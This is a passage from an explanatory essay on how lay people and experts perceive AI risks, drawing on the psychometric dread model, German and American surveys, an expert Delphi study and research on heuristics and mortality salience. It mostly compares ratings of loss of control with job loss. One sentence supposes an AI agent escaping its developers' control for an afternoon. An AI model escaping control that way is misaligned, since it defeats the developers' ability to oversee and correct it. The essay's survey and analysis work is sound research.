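Here L is a scale's loading on the factor, and z is how many standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the ratings are) the hazard's rating is above or below the average hazard's. Dividing by λ, the sum of the squared loadings, puts the result back into standard deviations.

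Nuclear power's dread rating of 5.28 is 2.65 standard deviations above the average of 2.84. That scale loads 0.90 on the dread factor, so it contributes about 2.4 to the sum. Adding the contributions of the other eight scales and dividing by 3.31 gives nuclear power a dread score of about 2.9, compared with 0.3 for motor vehicles. On unknown risk, nuclear power is about three-quarters of a standard deviation above the average hazard, and motor vehicles are about as far below it.

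### Why nuclear power can seem riskier than driving

The 2013 participants gave nuclear power an overall risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although car crashes kill far more people every year. The two hazards differ most on the scales that make up dread. People think a careful driver can avoid most of the danger, and they have learned to live with the rest. They think a nuclear accident could kill many people at once, whatever precautions those people took.

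Ignorance of death statistics can't fully explain why lay people and experts judge risk differently. *Rating the Risks*, an early report on this research, compared both groups' risk judgments with technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. Experts' judgments followed the estimates so closely that experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's judgments followed them only moderately. But Slovic and colleagues report that lay people estimate annual deaths fairly accurately when asked, so they must be counting something else as part of "risk".

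People seem to have been counting the possibility of a disaster when they judged nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* also reports that almost 40% expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the following year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it happening in the next year. Disaster potential could account for much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death count. It explained less about most of the other items, which have little potential for disaster.

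League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth.

### Dread and the demand for strict rules

Of the two factors, dread better predicted what lay people wanted done. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. Experts' judgments were much less closely related to how a hazard scored on the two factors. Slovic and colleagues suggest that some public conflicts over risk arise because experts and lay people mean different things by "risk".

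A dreaded AI hazard may not produce strong demand for rules. In 1978, perceived risk and the wish to reduce it had correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants, but in their 2013 replication, Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only about 0.2, too weak to distinguish from chance. The participants who had rated risks wanted driving to be almost eight times safer but nuclear power only two and a half times safer. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet on average people considered that level roughly acceptable.

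It's unclear why the link disappeared, because the two samples differed and many of the hazards had become safer since the 1970s. The participants also said how much safer each item should be, which is not quite the same as how strictly the government should regulate it. Still, the evidence that dread makes a hazard seem risky is stronger than the evidence that it makes people demand action.

### When a small accident seems like a warning

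In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. Even so, it led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and higher construction costs. Slovic and colleagues argued that people had taken the accident as a signal that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it, and that something worse could follow.

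They tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Some, like a bus skidding on ice, had familiar causes and revealed nothing new about the danger. Others revealed something new, like a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model, which would cast doubt on every car of that model. The suffering that participants attributed to an accident depended closely on how many people it killed. But how much it would worry them, and how much effort they thought should go into preventing another, depended on how much the accident revealed and were unrelated to the death toll.

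In a second study, 78 students considered 30 hazards and rated how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning to society. These ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with dread risk and 0.71 with unknown risk. The correlation with unknown risk was presumably higher because an accident reveals more when people don't yet understand the hazard. Combining the two factors raised the correlation to 0.92, so a hazard's place on the map closely predicted its rating.

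If the same holds for AI, an agent that escaped its developers' control for an afternoon and harmed nobody could cause more alarm than a fraud with many victims, but only if people saw the escape as a sign of worse to come. They might instead see it as an ordinary software fault, like the bus on the ice.

### A test with 1,004 hazards

Thirty hazards are too few to show whether the map works for hazards in general. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence, on overall riskiness and the same nine characteristics.

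The nine ratings predicted perceived risk very well. The researchers fitted a statistical model to some of the hazards and used it to predict the perceived risk of others, repeating this with different splits of the data. The model explained about 82% of the variation in perceived risk among hazards it had not been fitted to.

The two-factor map did less well. Two dimensions again explained almost 80% of the variation in the nine ratings, but most of that came from the first, which resembled dread. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge, which should have formed a separate unknown-risk factor, were related to the first dimension at least as closely as to the second. So with a long and varied list of hazards, dread remains a clear dimension, but unknown risk partly merges into it.

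A map made from the nine questions is also incomplete, because it can only show what researchers thought to ask about. Hussain and colleagues built a second model from free associations, the words people think of when they see another word. Adding it to the nine ratings raised the share of variation explained to 91%.

### What averages and lists can hide

A hazard's average rating may not reflect anyone's view of it. If half the people in a sample rate their dread of an AI hazard at 7 and the other half rate it at 1, the average is 4, and the hazard will appear on the map as moderately dreaded.

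A theory that explains why some hazards seem riskier than others may not explain why people disagree about the same hazard. Using answers from 95 lay people, Slovic and colleagues tested whether those who dreaded a given hazard more also thought it riskier. The correlation was 0.20 or higher for only 13 of the 30 hazards. Expected deadliness reached that level for 22 hazards, but six of the nine rating scales showed almost no relationship with perceived risk.

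This method probably understates the connection. If everyone in a sample dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some think it is riskier than others do. Another team questioned 367 people about nuclear power and deliberately included groups likely to disagree, such as environmental campaigners and nuclear engineers. The team found many of the same relationships that appeared in the averaged data. The theory therefore seems to apply to individuals too, though more weakly than the maps suggest.

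The factors also depend on which hazards are on the list. In *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers* (Alrawad, Lutfi and colleagues, 2022), 360 miners in Jordan and Egypt rated eight dangers at work, such as dust, explosives and landslides. Two factors again explained most of the variation, but the scale for how soon harm follows grouped with dread instead of unknown risk, where it usually belongs. The researchers dropped the scales for severity and scientific knowledge because they did not fit clearly with either factor.

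*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found a similar mix of stability and change in how Americans perceived COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, ratings of catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences belonged to one factor, and ratings of what the public and scientists don't know belonged to another. In two of the four, however, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

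That result makes the theory harder to apply to AI, because lack of control defines one of the hazards being compared. A person could consider an AI system uncontrollable without feeling much dread about it.

### Where loss of control should fall on the map

Loss of control seems like it should score high on both factors. By definition, people can no longer correct or stop the system. The damage could be catastrophic and fatal, and most people at risk would not have agreed to it. The hazard is also new, its worst effects lie in the future, and experts disagree about whether it will happen.

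A high score for unknown risk may not make a hazard more worrying, though. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that hazards higher in dread seemed riskier, while hazards higher in unknown risk seemed less risky, and the two effects were about equally large. Handguns, smoking and firefighting were among the hazards rated riskiest, and their dangers are well known. Newness did raise perceived risk when the researchers held the other eight scales constant, but so did the belief that the people exposed knew the danger precisely. These separate effects are uncertain because the study had only 30 hazards and the scales overlap so much.

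Even if unfamiliarity makes people worry less about losing control of AI, dread should make them worry about it much more than about job loss. Unemployment is an old danger that people have learned to live with, and it rarely kills anyone directly. The theory therefore seems to predict that loss of control will rank at or near the top of people's worries about AI, but in most surveys that let people compare the two, job loss ranks higher.

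## How do AI hazards score when people rate them?

In a detailed German survey that asked people to rate AI hazards one at a time, respondents gave loss of control a slightly higher risk score than job loss, as expected if dread makes a hazard seem risky. They also thought loss of control was much less likely to happen. A single question about worry would not reveal that difference.

### Seventy-one futures for AI

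In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 adults who resembled the German population in age, gender, education and region. The researchers drew up 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years, from being humorous to destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value (whether the development would be negative or positive). Participants also rated harm to society, but the researchers left this out of their analysis because it correlated so strongly with personal risk (0.93).

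The scores are average ratings converted to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as the midpoint. A risk score of 57 means an average rating of about 4.9 out of 6, not that 57% of people saw a risk. The table gives rounded scores for the statements closest to loss of control, jobs, privacy and misinformation, in order of risk.

| Within ten years … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
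| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| AI supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| AI knows everything about me | 44 | 61 | −22 | −47 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| AI controls what messages we receive | 52 | 56 | −18 | −41 |
| AI independently writes news | 56 | 50 | −4 | −23 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
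| AI considers humans a threat | −12 | 39 | −30 | −43 |
| AI threatens my professional future | −18 | 15 | −20 | −28 |

Loss of control ranked eighth of the 71 statements for risk, and job destruction ranked 18th. About 230 people rated each statement, so each risk score has a margin of error of roughly seven points, and the difference of eight or nine points between the two could be chance. The 28-point difference in likelihood is far too large to be chance. People ranked job destruction among the ten most likely developments and loss of control about halfway down the list.

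Privacy and misuse scored high on both risk and likelihood. No statement explicitly mentioned false information. The closest statements, about AI writing news and controlling the messages people receive, scored slightly lower than loss of control on risk but about 35 points higher on likelihood.

The German participants saw little threat to their own careers, just as employed Americans worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. If a poll had asked the Germans about "AI and your job", they would have rated loss of control well above it, at least on risk.

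People rated AI destroying humanity as a smaller personal risk than AI supervising their private lives, even though the first would presumably kill them. Some of them probably gave it a low score because they didn't believe it would happen, so the ratings probably reflect likelihood as well as severity. "Creates many jobs" scored 29 for risk, which suggests that some general unease about AI also went into every rating.

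The survey also asked people to choose the single most important focus for governing AI. Forty-five percent chose human control and supervision, compared with 13% for transparency and 12% for data protection. The phrase "human control" is as broad here as in the American poll on government priorities.

### What makes a scenario seem bad

Brauner and colleagues then looked for what separates the scenarios people dislike from those they welcome. They used linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of some ratings that best predicts another. On the scale in the table, their result is:

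value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

For loss of control, this gives 1.4 − 0.504 × 57 + 0.710 × (−24), or about −44, and the actual score was −46. For job destruction, it gives −33, and the actual score was −34. Perceived risk and benefit account for 96% of the differences in value among the 71 scenarios. Benefit has the larger weight, so people think worse of loss of control than of job destruction partly because they see even less use in it.

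Expected likelihood isn't in the equation. Its correlation with value was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, and its correlation with risk was 0.15. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) gives the question's wording in full. The question asked people to judge each development "assuming" that it came true, which meant setting likelihood aside. We therefore can't conclude from these correlations that people don't care how likely an AI hazard is. Their day-to-day worry about a development could still depend heavily on whether they expect it to happen.

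The 96% also needs some care because it describes averages for scenarios, which are much less noisy than individual opinions. People answered the short rating questions one after another, so someone with a bad feeling about a statement may have rated it poorly on every scale.

### How far this tests the dread theory

The researchers call their approach the psychometric model, but they used only a small part of the classic method and left out the scales that make up dread risk and unknown risk. Their results can therefore show that loss of control seems risky to people, but not that dread is the reason.

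The Basel Risk Norms include ratings of artificial intelligence on all nine of the classic scales, but as a single item among 1,004. One person rating "artificial intelligence" may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a machine uprising, so we can't tell from the average whether people dread loss of control more than unemployment.

Few studies have tested the theory directly on separate AI hazards. A good test would have the same people rate loss of control, job loss, deepfakes and AI-aided fraud on all nine scales, alongside familiar hazards such as nuclear power and driving. It would also need a description of what loss of control involves, because the wording "can no longer be controlled by humans" leaves out the consequences and doesn't rule out passive loss of control. Until someone runs such a test, a high dread score for loss of control is only a prediction from the theory, though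 a plausible one.

### Academics who work on AI

For their 2025 paper, Brauner and colleagues gave AI researchers the same 71 statements and compared their answers with the German public's. The two groups broadly agreed on which developments were likely (a correlation of 0.73) and agreed even more on which were good or bad (0.86). On average, the researchers saw more benefit and less risk, with a risk score of 19 compared with the public's 35. The groups disagreed most about particular hazards.

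| Within ten years … | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 67 | 38 | 62 |
| An elite influences AI | 28 | 52 | 45 | 57 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |

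Only about 25 researchers rated each statement, so their scores have margins of error of around 25 points, and most of the differences between their risk ratings and the public's could be chance. Three of the differences in likelihood ratings are too big to be chance. The researchers thought it far less likely than the public did that AI would escape human control or destroy humanity, and far more likely that it would favour some groups over others.

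In this comparison, the researchers rated biased AI, a near-term harm, as both more likely and riskier than loss of control. The public rated loss of control as slightly more likely than biased AI, and riskier by 19 points. This is roughly the reverse of the common picture, in which experts worry about rogue AI and the public worries about everyday harms.

The researchers thought that AI destroying humanity would be terrible but wouldn't happen. They gave it a value of −81, compared with −43 from the public, although the paper's text describes the public as the more negative group.

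Brauner and colleagues also conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does. This holds when they compare individuals, where the weight on risk in a person's overall view of AI was −0.195 among researchers and −0.361 among the public. When they compare scenarios, the weights are almost identical, at −0.483 and −0.504. Researchers and lay people seem to agree that riskier developments are worse, but a researcher who sees more risk than her colleagues isn't much more negative about AI overall.

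The ratings depend a great deal on who answered. The team wrote to about 450 AI researchers, starting with its own contacts, and kept 119 responses, 77 of them from Germany. Only 57 respondents described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, and the rest said they were well-informed or had basic knowledge. People who have chosen to build a technology probably think better of it than average, and most of them may never have studied how it might escape control. The answers also predate September 2025, a year before the public warnings of autumn 2026, so both groups might now rate loss of control as more likely.

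### Germany and China

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the same statements to compare 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. The Chinese participants saw less risk on average than the German participants (4 against 18) and more benefit (22 against 7). They also viewed the scenarios positively overall (20), while the German participants viewed them negatively (−12).

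German participants gave loss of control a risk score of 70. Chinese participants gave it 7 and also thought it unlikely, with a likelihood score of −37. The Chinese participants rated job destruction as both more likely and riskier than loss of control, as in most American polls, while the Germans rated loss of control as riskier.

These results support only tentative conclusions. Both samples came through the researchers' personal networks, were highly educated and had median ages under 30. Only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement, and the researchers themselves advise caution about single items. The 52 Germans gave AI destroying humanity a risk score of −21, while the 1,100 Germans in the researchers' larger survey gave it 42. The 52 also rated AI "increasing social justice" as riskier than anything else on the list. The difference in overall optimism is more believable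 because it draws on every rating, and the researchers point out that earlier work also found more positive views of AI in China.

### What people notice without a list

All these participants reacted to hazards that researchers presented to them. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied which hazards people would think of on their own. In August 2025 they recruited 960 Americans online and showed each of them one of 24 everyday situations involving an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, a cook asks Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Half the participants read only the situation and said what could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong (Waso suggests a cereal that contains nuts) and judged how likely that was in real life.

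When participants had to think of a failure themselves, they mostly thought of bad answers. Around 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% mentioned hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. They rarely mentioned malicious use or developers' data collection, though both appear often in public reports of AI incidents. When participants instead judged failures that the researchers described, they tended to rate the ones caused by users as the most likely. For example, everyone who read about pupils getting Waso to write their essays thought it very likely.

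We can't judge from this study how readily people think of loss of control. None of its 12 types of failure is an AI system escaping human control, and a recipe request is unlikely to bring that to mind. Most situations also put the participant in the role of the user, which the researchers say may have discouraged people from imagining users as the source of harm. And 93% of participants already used generative AI, so they had seen many bad answers. Non-users might have listed different problems, since those in this sample were more likely to object to how developers gather data.

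### What 272 specialists fear

The academics in the German comparison were mostly people who develop or study AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed specialists in AI risks and got different results, which they report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts went through three rounds covering 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing unintended goals.

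For each risk, the experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity if governments and companies carried on as they were:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
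|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are too close together for their order to mean anything. The table also has no single entry for loss of control, which is split between two risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident. Misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is listed separately, outside the top five. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 9% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

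With the same precautions, the figure for inequality and unemployment was 11%. So even these specialists did not rate misalignment clearly above the economic harms that worry the public. The definition of catastrophe may have brought the two ratings closer, since mass unemployment could meet it by costing $100 billion without killing anyone.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 27%, followed by power centralisation (24%), disinformation (22%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (both just under 22%). Like the public, the experts weren't always most concerned about the risks they rated most severe. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth for concern but only 20th for severity. Splitting loss of control into two items could also have lowered its rank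 on this list, since an expert who feared it might have picked either one.

### Where lay and expert orders agree

The groups agree most clearly about deliberate misuse. The German public and the academics both gave criminal use of AI the highest risk score. The specialists were most concerned about weapons and cyberattacks. Americans who had to choose in September 2026 were more worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents. False information also ranks high among the specialists and in many public surveys.

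The public and specialists differ most over jobs. Job loss ranks first in the largest American survey, but inequality and unemployment are not among the specialists' five most severe risks or their five most common concerns. Specialists worry more than the public about who will control AI. They put power centralisation near the top of both lists, while the German public rated the influence of an elite as less risky than loss of control, surveillance or job destruction.

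The two groups of experts may disagree less about loss of control than their answers suggest. The academics called it unlikely, and the specialists gave misalignment a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. An event with a 17% chance is also unlikely, so someone who gave that estimate would have chosen a point near the "will not happen" end of the German scale. The questions also differed. The academics were asked whether people would lose control of AI within ten years, while the specialists were asked how much damage misalignment would do within five.

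Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their experts. In the Delphi study, experts judged severity only for risks in their own field. People often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious, and those who dismiss misalignment are unlikely to study it for a living. This could raise the severity ratings of every risk on the list, by different amounts. The German comparison probably has the opposite bias, because its experts were people who work on AI, and many of them had no professional reason to examine the hazards they rated. Experts can therefore seem more or less worried than the public about loss of control, depending on which experts researchers survey.

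## Why does loss of control worry people less than its dread would predict?

The best-supported explanation is that people doubt AI will escape human control. In the German survey, people rated loss of control as slightly riskier than job destruction but much less likely. Hoes and Gilardi found that Americans thought existential risks from AI were less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. Psychologists and campaigners have offered many other explanations, from a reluctance to think about death to the influence of science fiction. Researchers have tested few of these on AI, and one of the best known rests on experiments that keep failing to replicate.

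In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, argue that human psychology works against warnings of extinction. They name three barriers: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers they haven't experienced. But they also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about loss of control, while 57% of people in their own five-country survey were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. On those figures, there is no gap in concern for the barriers to explain. The barriers might still help explain why AI ranks low among the problems people consider important, and why warnings of extinction have produced no mass movement.

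### Does judged likelihood decide priorities?

If people prioritized dangers by how bad and how likely they were, their doubts about loss of control would explain why they rank it low. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) examined this for extinction from any cause, including AI, in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Their median American participant put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%. Asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the very highest priority of governments and society, participants gave a median answer of 30%.

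So most people seem to think extinction is too unlikely to be the top priority, but their answers are inconsistent. In the same survey of 185 people, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, while 71% estimated the risk to be below the level at which they said it should be the top priority. At least a third must have given both answers. When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

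Coleman and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether changing these beliefs changes people's priorities. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. The researchers hoped the comparison would make clear how much worse extinction would be. It lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other current issues than the other participants did.

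In the other experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, yet both groups gave extinction the same priority. Priorities seem fairly fixed, although the training also taught that unlikely disasters can deserve priority, which may have offset the effect of the lower estimates.

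People's belief that loss of control is unlikely therefore explains how they rate AI risks better than it explains why AI ranks low among political issues. In Jain's survey of voters, too, those who thought extinction from AI was likely were only slightly more likely than others to rank AI among their top two issues.

### Examples that come to mind

People may think loss of control is unlikely because they can't recall any examples of it. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether certain letters, including K, appear more often as the first letter of English words or as the third. Most said the first, although K is more common in third place. Words that start with K are easier to think of, and people seem to have taken that to mean they were more common. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something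 is by how easily examples come to mind.

If people judge AI risks by this heuristic, they should overestimate harms they have seen in the news, such as deepfakes, and underestimate those with no examples. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain the strong public reaction to chatbot-linked suicides, which set off a surge in online searches. The searches show that people were interested, but they don't show that people had come to think such deaths were common. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report a direct test, such as asking some participants to recall incidents of AI systems evading control before estimating how likely loss of control is.

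A related idea is that people fear harms that earlier technologies have already caused. Anthropic points out that the most common worries in its survey all have a precedent: automation has cost people their jobs, smartphones have made people dependent, and social media has spread misinformation. This is plausible, but Anthropic noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and someone looking for a precedent could find one for almost any harm. Computer viruses, for example, have been spreading beyond their creators' control since the 1980s, yet fewer people worry about AI "going rogue". A fairer test would be to have one group rate how familiar each harm seems and check whether those ratings predict another group's worries.

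Fiction has plenty of examples of people losing control of AI, but writers disagree about their effect. Trippenbach and colleagues say that films like *The Matrix* help people imagine the danger but make it seem to belong with superheroes and killer robots. Hilliard and two colleagues argue in *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) that films and a lack of education about AI have instead made people too afraid of a takeover. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and one chain includes the similar claim that a century of robot stories has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step.

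The availability heuristic favours Hilliard's side, because a vivid film should make a takeover easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Fiction would reduce worry only if people dismissed the idea because they knew it from films. Both effects could occur in different people. But the claim about education fits the survey evidence poorly, because Americans who told YouGov in 2024 that they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned than average about extinction.

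### Distance and personal experience

Another explanation is that loss of control feels remote. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about events that are unlikely, socially distant, or far away in time or space. In one of their early experiments, students who imagined doing something the next year described its purpose, while those who imagined doing it the next day were more likely to describe the practical steps.

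Most people probably see loss of control as distant in time and unlikely, and the phrase is abstract. If distance reduces worry, a description that makes the danger seem closer should increase it. But likelihood is one of the theory's four kinds of distance, so saying that loss of control feels distant is partly repeating that people think it unlikely.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a remote policy problem feels closer, though not with AI risk. The researchers built a program that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which the problem affects them. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story had the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In another, with 894 people, the story described a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the participant's everyday life.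 Other participants read an expert's story on the same topic or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Compared with the expert's story, writing a personal one made both problems feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy views varied much more, with support rising by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security and only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with the unrelated writing, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

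The satellite attack is the closer parallel to loss of control, because it is a technical danger that few people have thought about. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the topic. These results give some reason to expect that a personal story about loss of control would move people. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues measured support for policies, not worry, and their results don't show that distance is why loss of control worries people less than job loss does.

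Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, they say, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They infer this effect on engagement from research on memory. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Timothy Rogers and two colleagues found that people remembered adjectives better after deciding whether the words described themselves than after answering other questions about the words. The memory experiments don't show that people worry less about dangers they can't relate to their own lives, so separate evidence is needed for that.

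Anthropic's data partly support this explanation. Postgraduates, whose work overlaps more with what AI can do, were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. In a separate study of 81,000 Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline, and they were among the occupations most worried about cognitive dependency.

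But people can worry about harms that don't affect them personally. About a fifth of those worried about becoming dependent on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Far more Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than fear for their own, yet job loss is still at the top of people's worries, so personal relevance doesn't determine the order.

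### Feelings and very large numbers

The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge how risky something is by whether it feels good or bad. In a 2000 study, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that a technology was very beneficial tended to judge it less risky, even though they had read nothing new about its risks.

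This heuristic seems to predict the wrong result for AI. Germans felt more negatively about loss of control than about job destruction. If they had relied on their feelings, they should have considered loss of control at least as likely, but they thought it much less likely. The heuristic could still explain the gap if the words "humans can no longer control AI" aroused little feeling, but the negative ratings suggest otherwise.

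Slovic has also argued that people become numb to large numbers of deaths. In the abstract of their CSER lecture, *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, he and Scott Slovic say that people respond strongly to a single person in need but often ignore mass tragedies, because large numbers evoke little feeling. If so, people may give the death of everyone on Earth little more weight than a much smaller disaster.

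In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to consider a future with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. Participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the thought experiment, considered the second difference greater, because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future.

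Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% agreed with Parfit. The share rose to 50% when the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, and to 77% when they described that future as far better than the present. When the victims were zebras, 44% agreed. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering, especially when the victims are human, and neglect the long-term consequences.

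Anyone who simply counted deaths would also call the first difference greater, because in a world of eight billion people it amounts to 6.4 billion deaths and the second to 1.6 billion. This judgment is therefore different from being numb to large numbers. The result also can't explain why loss of control ranks below job loss, because even a catastrophe that spared a fifth of humanity would be far worse than mass unemployment.

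Ratings of AI risks offer more support for numbing. Germans rated AI supervising their private lives as riskier than AI destroying humanity, and Americans rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same. But rating scales have a ceiling, so someone who rates misinformation 8 out of 10 can rate extinction no higher than 10, however much worse they think it would be.

### Do people avoid thinking about death?

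According to terror management theory, people feel anxious when they remember that they will die, and cling to their self-esteem and their culture's values for protection. In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something like dental pain. After a few minutes on another task, they all rate an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will judge it more harshly. An influential review of 277 experiments on the theory found a moderate average effect, equivalent to a correlation of 0.35 (cited in Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023, *Not so terrifying after all?*).

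Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message saying AI will kill everyone triggers these defences, so people notice it and then dismiss it. But the basic effect has not replicated well. In Many Labs 4, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff had 21 American laboratories repeat one of the classic experiments with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with advice from several of the original researchers and the rest designed their own, but neither group found the effect.

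Treger and colleagues failed to find the effect in five further studies. In the first, 47 participants wrote about all human life suddenly ending, a topic closer to a warning about AI than one's own death is. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family, although with groups this small the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers had not planned these studies as replications. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed attempts, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

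Selective publication may explain why the older literature looked so strong. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, reviewed 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm they have in mind. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but various corrections for publication bias gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

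One part of the theory has held up better. In an experiment with 3,447 people in 11 countries, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed that writing about death makes death-related words come to mind more easily. The effect was stronger without a delay, which most of the theory's supporters would not expect. The evidence is weaker for the theory's next step, that thinking about death makes people defensive.

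Even a successful replication would show only that people who think about death judge critics of their country more harshly, not that they ignore warnings. Research on frightening health messages addresses how people respond to warnings more directly. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that such messages generally improved people's attitudes and led them to seek more information. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

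*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also provides some evidence specific to AI. The audience at a Harvard talk on AI existential risk raised its median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development from 50% to 70%. People who came to such a talk were presumably willing to think about extinction, but those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most, which would be surprising if the topic repelled newcomers.

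### If death repels people, why did they protest against nuclear war?

Nuclear war also threatens mass death, yet it produced large protest movements. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 American film about a nuclear attack, as fiction that made people take an issue more seriously. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract. Bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, children saw the pictures at school, and millions of people in Europe and Asia had lived through the bombing of their own cities. Campaigners in the 1950s and 1960s remembered the Second World War, and it was still within living memory in 1983.

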